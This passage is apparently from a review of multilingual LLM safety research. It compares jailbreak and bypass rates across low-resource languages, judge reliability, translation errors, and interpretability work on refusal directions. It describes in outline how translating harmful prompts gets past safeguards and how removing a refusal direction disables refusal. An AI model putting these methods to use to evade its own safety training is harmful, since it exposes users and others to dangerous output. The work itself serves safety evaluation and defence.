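*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) is the widest test and gives the least reassuring results. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and measured how many of the prompts that a model had handled safely in English received an unsafe answer after translation. Migone's mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

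Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluations and so benefits from demand for them. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same test. It covered ten models and the same number of languages as the later analysis. The models gave more than 210,000 answers, or about 270 per model in each language. Commercial software translated the prompts, and people checked samples. An automated grader labelled the answers.

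Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Yoruba and isiZulu) and Nilo-Saharan languages (such as Dinka and Kanuri) than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a model gave unsafe answers 30% of the time in a low-resource Indo-European language, the equivalent rate in the other two families would be about 41% to 45%.

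The differences between language families may partly reflect bad translations. Migone reports that much the same families had the highest bypass rates for every model, but that this pattern is confounded by garbled translations. The differences between models are better supported, because they remained after every statistical control. The rates are still a poor guide to which model is safest, since nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the rates in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity.

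### Two tests of West African languages

In *LSR* (2026), Faruna of Fagmart Lab tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

These figures may greatly exaggerate the effect of language, because the English requests were blunt while those in the other languages were framed with stories, history or traditional roles. Such framing can itself make a model less likely to refuse. Faruna argues that language mattered more than framing, but the main comparison changed both at once.

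The program that detected refusals mostly searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this problem.

The sample is also very small. Eight refusals out of 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 33% and 79%. Faruna also defines a measure of how much of a model's English refusal behaviour is lost:

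RCD = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

For Yoruba, the formula gives 1 − 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.39, but the paper reports 0.35. All four reported values are the English rate minus the other language's rate, which understates the loss as the formula defines it.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) provides stronger evidence for Yoruba. It tested six models with 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in Yoruba and Pidgin than in English. In Pidgin, prompts about cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the safeguards. In Yoruba, the models often failed to engage with the request, and the paper identifies comprehension as the main obstacle.

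### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. The replication of MultiJail is the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, but its low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Swahili's share of crawled pages is nearly nine times isiZulu's, and Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers. In 2023, GPT-4 was four times as likely to give a harmful answer in isiZulu as in Bengali. Equal rates in Bengali and English therefore do not show that a model is equally safe in Hmong or Igala. For Quechua, the closest result is from a 2023 test of Guarani, another Indigenous language of South America, and two-thirds of those answers were unclear.

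Official testing has also included larger languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in lower-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. It cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and involving government bodies from seven other countries and the EU. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two open models in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili.

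The results also depend on which models were tested. In the MultiJail replication, the closed models had small gaps in safety between languages, and the largest gaps were in open models. But the open models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 were no less safe in the low-resource languages, so differences in safety training probably matter more than whether a model is open. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, even found that some models were more vulnerable in English. Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests, so the exact rates are out of date.

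Bad translation can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. If the request turns into nonsense, the model has nothing harmful to answer, and the rate falls. If the translation only softens the request, the model may answer something it would have refused in English, and a grader who compares the answer with the original prompt may label it as harmful.

Harmful requests lose some of their meaning or intent in translation often enough to matter. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes a strict check of 296 harmful requests translated by small GPT-5 models, in which another model judged whether each translation kept the full meaning and the harmful intent.

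| Language | Translations that kept meaning and intent |
|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 91.2% |
| Lao | 88.5% |
| Igbo | 74.0% |

About a quarter of the Igbo requests failed the translation check. Errors at this rate could hide or create much of a measured gap in refusal rates. MultiJail avoids most of these errors by using native speakers. Marx and Dunaiski instead discarded most of the machine translations, but the remaining prompts may be simpler than the discarded ones.

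The measure matters most for the contrast between Migone and Lee and colleagues. A gap compares two overall rates. A bypass rate counts only the answers that change from safe to unsafe:

bypass rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in translation / prompts safe in English

Suppose a model answers 100 harmful prompts and gives 30 unsafe answers in English. The table shows two possible results after translation.

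| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English, unsafe in translation | 14 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Unsafe in English, safe in translation | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Unsafe answers in translation | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Gap | 0 points | 20 points |
| Bypass rate | 20% | 40% |

In language A, the model has a bypass rate of 20% but no gap, because as many answers became safe as became unsafe. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language, since at temperatures above zero a model can refuse an English request once and answer it the next time. To find how much translation adds, a researcher would have to run the English prompts twice and compare the bypass rate between those two runs with the bypass rate after translation.

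In Welo Data's earlier analysis, translation raised the overall unsafe rate by at most 25 percentage points, well below Migone's highest bypass rate of 44.4%. However, the size of the increase alone doesn't show how safe a model is. The models with the largest increases were relatively safe in English, while some of those with the smallest were unsafe in every language. Comparing models therefore requires the rates in each language as well as the difference between them.

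Both measures can also count a deflection as safe. In *TukaBench*, deflections rose more consistently than harmful answers when the prompts changed from English to African languages.

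## Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and answers the other 20. Given the same requests in Amharic, it understands only 50. If it refuses those at the same rate as in English, it refuses 40, answers 10 and gives irrelevant replies to the 50 it didn't understand. The attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the model still helps with one in five of the harmful requests it understands. Scoring answers only as safe or unsafe would make the model look safer in Amharic.

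*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, a study from the National University of Singapore, tested models on harmful requests that included a link to a web page, which the models could fetch before answering. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed near 25%, while answers that failed to do the task in any usable way rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

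The team also asked the models to summarise in English what each request was for. The small models managed this for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four other languages. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, harmful answers became less common only for requests the models did not understand (from 63.8% to 53.7%). For requests they understood, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. Larger models understood more, and most of their harmless answers were real refusals. A model sorted the answers into these categories, and the team did not check its labels against human ones.

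### TukaBench and its three labels

*TukaBench* labels deflection separately from refusal and jailbreaking. The benchmark covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa, each with more than ten million speakers. A model judge, GPT-4.1, labels an answer as refused if the tested model clearly declined, as jailbroken if it produced the harmful content, and as deflected if the answer was irrelevant, incomplete or evasive.

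The team used three sets of harmful prompts:

- **Translated:** 100 English prompts from an existing test, JailbreakBench. Software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations without changing the Western setting.
- **Adapted:** the same 100 prompts, localised with African names, places and institutions. A prompt about cheating in online exams became one about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams.
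- **Newly written:** 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English about local harms, such as mobile-money scams. Native speakers then localised them for each language. The team discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so this set is harder than a random sample.

The table shows results for all three sets combined. The averages cover 16 models, and the African figures leave out isiXhosa, which is missing some results.

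| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Grok-3 | 32.8% | 31.5% | 59.4% | 45.8% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
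| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, harmful answers barely increased, while refusals fell by 15 points and deflections more than tripled. Deflections rose in 15 of the 16 models, while harmful answers rose in ten and fell in six.

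One way to adjust for deflection is to look only at answers that either refuse or comply:

harmful share = harmful / (harmful + refused)

In English, this gives 15.8 / (15.8 + 78.1), or 16.8%. In the African languages, it gives 17.2 / (17.2 + 62.7), or 21.5%. The increase is 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 points in the plain attack success rate. (The published African averages differ slightly from the mean of the 16 individual results, which would give 20.8%.)

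The adjustment matters most for GPT-3.5. Its attack success rate was slightly lower in the African languages than in English, but its harmful share rose from 41% to 68%. For Grok-4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, the harmful share fell, so deflection does not explain their lower rates of harmful answers.

The adjusted figure assumes that if the models had understood the deflected requests, they would have refused the same share of them as of the others. That may be wrong, since the requests a model understands may be simpler or more familiar. Without the assumption, the average harmful rate in the African languages could be anywhere from 17.2%, if the models would have refused every deflected request, to 37.3%, if they would have complied with all of them.

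### Translated and localised prompts

The combined averages don't show the large difference between the sets of prompts. The next table gives results for each set separately, for the eight models with results in all seven African languages. Its figures are averages of the rates that *TukaBench* gives for each model and language.

| Prompts | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
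|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 3.3% | 13.4% | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| Adapted | 14.9% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 19.5% |
| Newly written | 20.5% | 19.1% | 7.0% | 22.2% |

Harmful answers to the translated prompts were four times as common in the African languages as in English, while harmful answers to the newly written prompts were slightly less common in the African languages. The combined averages show so little change because 343 of the 543 prompts were newly written.

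The team concludes that tests using only translated prompts underestimate the risk to people who use these models in Africa. The rates support this. However, localising the prompts raised harmful answers by 5 points in the African languages and by almost 12 points in English, so most of the effect comes from their content. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse requests like those in it. The adapted prompts also tend to be more detailed than the originals, which may matter as much as their African setting.

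### Newer models

Later models refused far more often in the African languages. Among OpenAI's models, the refusal rate rose from 17.8% for GPT-3.5 to 60.7% for GPT-4o and 83.1% for GPT-5.2, while harmful answers and deflections both fell. Grok-4.3 improved on Grok-3 in the same way.

Better comprehension can also produce more harmful answers. On the newly written prompts in Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50.1% and gave harmful answers to 13.1%, while Grok-4.3 deflected only 27.4% and gave harmful answers to 18.4%. Refusals rose more than harmful answers did, from 36.7% to 54.2%. Even GPT-5.2 failed to refuse 43% of these prompts in Amharic, compared with 17% in English.

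### What counts as a deflection

Models can deflect prompts they understand, so deflection does not measure only incomprehension. The models deflected 6.1% of the harmful prompts in English, which they understand well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9%. Some of these answers may be polite evasions. Others may be incomplete, because the team limited reasoning models' output to 2,000 tokens, and a model that uses most of them for reasoning has few left for its answer.

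The 100 harmless prompts in *TukaBench* help to separate refusal from failure to understand, since a model has less reason to evade a harmless question. Across eight models, the average deflection rate for these prompts rose from 12.6% in English to 27.9% in six African languages. This increase of 15 points is about the same as the increase for harmful prompts, so most of the extra deflection probably comes from poor comprehension.

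The team also tested versions of the newly written prompts that mix English with an African language, as many bilingual people do. Deflections fell in ten of twelve models. In nine of those ten, the rate of harmful answers changed by less than four percentage points, so refusals mostly replaced the deflections. In the tenth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, harmful answers rose from 2.7% to 26.8%, far above its rate in English, so better comprehension cannot be the whole explanation. In the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-27B, mixing in English increased deflections by more than 20 points.

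Some apparent refusals are failures to understand. In *IndicJR* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, models declined some harmless requests by wrongly stating that the user had supplied no usable text. Other answers begin with a refusal and then help anyway. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scores how far an answer legitimises or enables harm.

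### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, used a statistical model to separate several possible causes of an unsafe answer. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here, language models take the place of pupils and harmful prompts take the place of questions. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is:

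P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼ,L) − (βᵢ + γ_L + τᵢ,L)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (model robustness) | How reliably the model answers safely in English |
| δ (model and language) | How much more or less robust that model is in this language |
| β (prompt hardness) | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
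| γ (language difficulty) | How much harder the language makes all prompts, for all models |
| τ (prompt-specific gap) | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| α (discrimination) | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weaker ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, and a prompt has a hardness of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The table adds one difficulty at a time in Bengali.

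| | Value inside σ | Probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 88% |
| Bengali, with a language difficulty of 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| The model is also less robust in Bengali (δ = −0.5) | 1 | 73% |
| The prompt also has a specific gap of 2 | −1 | 27% |

A raw attack success rate would mix all of these effects together.

The data alone cannot fully separate them either, because raising every τ in Bengali by 1 and lowering γ by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. So the team chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave similarly across languages and held their gaps close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most gaps are small unless the data show otherwise. In simulations with realistic gaps, between 2.5% and 27% of the 40 chosen prompts did not behave the same across languages, depending on how common such gaps were.

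The team applied the method to MultiJail, testing 16 base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with up to four temperature and sampling settings each, for 61 configurations. They ran every prompt ten times per language in each configuration, which produced 1.9 million answers. The share of prompts with a prompt-specific gap larger than the language's general effect was highest in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in the low-resource languages, sometimes refusing a prompt on one attempt and complying on the next.

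The formula has no term for comprehension. If models respond to Bengali prompts with harmless nonsense and the judge labels it safe, Bengali will appear to be a language in which it is easy to be safe. In this study, however, the judge could mark an answer as irrelevant, incoherent or missing, and the team excluded those answers from the analysis, which made up only 0.7% of the total.

### Models that are least safe in English

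English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counting base models is more informative because several configurations share one, and English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 base models.

The difference between languages was large only for some models. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In its versions without reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so its rates in different languages cannot differ by much.

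Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, another multilingual set of prompts. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. The pattern appears in more than one test, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts. They do not know the cause.

Poor comprehension could have made Grok look safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than it is, so the team had GPT-4.1-mini check the answers for signs that Grok had not understood the prompt. It found such signs in an average of 2.2% of answers, with the highest rate, 4.0%, in Javanese. Removing these answers raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate. In the examples the team read, Grok typically gave a detailed harmful answer in English and a short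 refusal in the low-resource language.

In this check, an answer counted as a failure to understand only if the model said it could not read the language, asked for a translation, replied in an unrelated language or wrote something clearly disconnected from the prompt. Any answer that engaged with the content counted as genuine, even if the model had misread the request. The team did not run the full check on the other model families.

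### How far the two studies conflict

GPT-4.1 labelled 20.1% of answers in *TukaBench* as deflections, which seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 2.2%. Part of the difference comes from the labels, because *TukaBench* also counts evasive and incomplete answers as deflections. Subtracting the English deflection rate of 6.1% leaves about 14 points that could be due to language.

The choice of languages explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Swahili is the only African language in both, and both used Swahili prompts translated from English. The eight models in the earlier table deflected an average of 4.1% of *TukaBench*'s translated Swahili prompts, compared with 1.8% of the English ones. Grok-4.3 deflected 3% in Swahili and 4% in English, which is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Grok failed to understand 1.8% of its Swahili prompts. Poor comprehension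 has little effect on the results of recent commercial models in Swahili, but a large effect in languages such as Amharic and Igbo, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

The studies also partly agree about Grok. In *TukaBench*, Grok-4 gave harmful answers to 23.1% of prompts in English and 9.0% in the African languages, while its refusals rose from 72.1% to 78.7%. The studies disagree about DeepSeek. On the translated prompts, DeepSeek-3.2 gave harmful answers to none of the prompts in English but 19% in the African languages.

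### How well model judges label the answers

Both studies relied on model judges, which may understand a low-resource language poorly. To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, the *TukaBench* team had native speakers label 1,500 answers from five models in six languages. Three speakers labelled each answer, and the majority label served as the reference. The team later tested two newer judges the same way.

| Language | Answers that speakers labelled as deflections | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | With Gemini 3.5 | With Claude Opus 5 |
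|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.2% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 9.6% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 22.0% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 38.8% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 63.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

GPT-4.1 agreed less often with speakers of languages that had more deflections. In Amharic, a judge that labelled every answer a deflection would have matched the speakers at least as often as GPT-4.1 did. The team suggests the Amharic script is the cause, partly because of the token tax, but did not test this separately. The newer judges did better on average, though not in Swahili.

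Deflections are hard for people to label too. The three Amharic speakers each chose a different label for 14% of the answers, and the team left those answers out when calculating agreement.

GPT-4.1 may also label too many answers as refusals. In the full benchmark, it labelled 66% of the same five models' answers in African languages as refusals, but speakers gave that label to only 35% of the answers in their sample. This comparison is rough because the sample contained 50 prompts per language and may have been harder than the rest. If GPT-4.1's labelling caused much of the difference, the real rates of harmful answers and deflections are higher than the published averages.

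*SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models on spoken prompts, uses the same three labels and shows where such errors tend to occur. A GPT-4.1 judge and human annotators disagreed in 54 of 360 comparisons. In 52 of those cases, one of them had chosen deflection. In the other two, one had labelled the response a refusal and the other a harmful answer.

Refusals are easier to recognise than harmful help in other tests as well. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of English prompts into Chinese and Spanish. They compared two model judges with human labels for 185 answers, and both judges agreed with people more often on whether a model had refused than on whether it had given unsafe help. They recommend interpreting refusal rates and unsafe-help rates separately.

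Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement, 93% to 97%, between people and their judge, GPT-5.2, on whether an answer was safe, which is easier to decide than which of three labels fits. The check was also weaker in the smallest languages. In Swahili, the people and the judge agreed on all 30 answers, but the people read them through Google Translate. The team also compared three model judges, whose verdicts differed on 16% of the Javanese answers and 7% of the Italian ones.

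Few studies test their model judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges for many different tasks. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper used three models to score answers in Yoruba without any human check. Ten papers relied on GPT models alone. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific, so the review found no evidence on how well model judges work in Quechua or Māori.

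### Translating answers before grading them

Researchers can translate answers into English so that the judge doesn't have to read a low-resource language, as they did in the two best-known tests of 2023. But translation can change the result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the harmfulness labels for answers in the four lower-resource languages matched the labels for their English translations in 72% to 95% of cases. A translation system may turn broken Igbo into fluent English, or garble an answer that was clear in the original. Either error makes it harder to tell a deflection from a real answer.

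Back-translation is also a common way to check the prompts, but it can miss errors. If a system translates "drugs" with a word that means only "medicine", it may turn that word back into "drugs", and the English will look unchanged. The result also depends on how the two English versions are compared. Zhou and colleagues scored theirs by the overlap between strings of characters and warn that this does not measure meaning. Dropping the word "not" lowers such a score only slightly, and by less than replacing "car" with "automobile" does.

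### Errors in the test prompts

Human translations also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail. The raters judged 40 of the 945 translations to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total.

Translation changed the meaning of two English prompts, so the results for them don't show how models respond to the original requests. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm became one about how to heat a car, yet the judge labelled 57% of the answers unsafe. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it, and 91% of the answers counted as safe.

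Such errors have little effect on the averages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. But the errors are common among the most extreme results, and the car prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. This prompt is part of the reason the team found that large gaps were especially common for prompts about theft.

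An accurate translation can still change how serious a request seems. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or US Social Security numbers, which mean less to a reader in Thailand or Bangladesh.

Some of the prompts are not harmful in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. A model that refuses to answer it gets a point for safety, although the refusal leaves someone without help against fraud.

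## What happens inside a model that does not refuse

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it did not detect the harm, or because it detected the harm and still did not refuse. Both failures can produce the same answer, so researchers cannot distinguish them by refusal rates. In open models, they can investigate which failure occurred by reading and changing the numbers the model computes while it processes the request.

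### Safety training mostly in English

Most safety examples are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing and improving safety and found that 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English. One dataset used machine translation to cover 106 languages, and the other 143 together covered 31. In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* still described safety training as heavily focused on English, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found only a few papers in which researchers had trained models on safety examples in several languages.

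In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated a public English dataset of human-rated answers into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture, first to imitate the good answers and then with preference training. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of the model. The table uses the harmful share, which leaves out irrelevant answers.

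| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful share, high-resource | Harmful share, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on translated good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Preference training added | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Meta's training lowered the share of harmful responses by 41.8 percentage points in high-resource languages and by 23.4 points in low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 44.8, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.) The team's own preference training made the model worse. That training relied on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

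The chat version also gave relevant answers to 90.8% of the high-resource prompts but only 36.8% of the low-resource ones. Multiplying these rates by the share of relevant answers that were harmful gives the share of all answers that were harmful, which is about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. A plain attack success rate would therefore have made the model look safer in low-resource languages.

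Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining because the gap between low- and high-resource languages appeared even when every language had the same number of safety examples. A model that barely knows Igbo may not learn much from examples in Igbo. But the examples may also have been poor, since a fairly small translation model produced them. The team's other evidence is weak because the gap did not shrink in a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, which gave harmful responses 2.4 percentage points less often in both groups of languages.

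The study also includes Māori, for which results are rare. GPT-4 gave relevant answers to 74% of the harmful Māori prompts, and 32% of those relevant answers were harmful, so about 24% of all its Māori answers were harmful. In nine high-resource languages, between 0% and 2% of relevant answers were harmful.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal in English. To find it, researchers record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

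r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Dividing it by its length gives a direction v of length 1, which researchers can use to score any prompt x:

v = r / ‖r‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here, h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, usually at its last token. The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. The score is the prompt's projection onto the direction, or how far along it the prompt lies.

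Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (3, 4) for harmful ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The average harmless prompt scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 5, so the new prompt's score is closer to the harmless average.

The direction causally influences refusal. Removing it from a chat model's activations made the model largely unable to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

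Treating refusal as a single direction is still a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model cannot do. This matters in low-resource languages, where a model may refuse because it did not understand the request. However, pushing a model along any of these directions had a similar effect: it refused more often, whether the requests were harmful or harmless.

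### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset. Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language where they had refused them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as well, and the directions were roughly parallel to one another.

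*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) uses a different method and also finds support for a shared mechanism. It identifies a small set of neurons, the individual units of a model, that affect refusal in both high-resource and other languages. Suppressing these neurons made models less safe in many of the other languages at once.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' test, was the exception. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

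Wang and colleagues suggest that models fail outside English because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is 1 when the groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's scores were 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of the harmful German prompts, so weak separation on this measure cannot explain why it complied so often in Yoruba.

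*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Compliance here means any answer other than a refusal, including an irrelevant one.

| Language of the prompts | Silhouette score | Compliance, unmodified model | Without the English direction | Without the Bashkir direction |
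|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | 99.8% | 5.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 99.8% | 43.9% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 99.1% | 84.6% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 97.7% | 72.2% |

The English direction affected refusal in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction did not reliably affect it in any of them. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. A direction computed from prompts that a model rarely refuses may therefore capture something other than refusal.

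The result also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two were most alike around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction was most like the English one around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at one layer can therefore miss a signal at another. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages studied, so some of the Bashkir results may reflect bad translations.

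### Harm recognised without a refusal

Aziz and colleagues tested directly whether models recognise the harm in prompts they do not refuse. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The next table gives the shares of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

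| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |
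| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |

Qwen refused harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba almost equally often, so its 43.5% refusal rate is weak evidence of safety. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the low refusal rates do not mean that all the other answers were harmful. People who checked 600 of the judge's labels agreed with 92.5% of them. Most of the errors were answers wrongly labelled as refusals.

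The team computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They used AUROC, where 50% is chance, to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. AUROC was above 85% for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had high AUROC but low refusal rates.

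Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones. When the team added increasing amounts of the direction, refusals recovered, but low-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but do not refuse.

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from safety tests and its harmless ones from a general set of instructions. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, which may account for part of the separation. The scores also worked on two other sets of harmful prompts, including MultiJail, but the team again paired them with harmless prompts from PolyRefuse.

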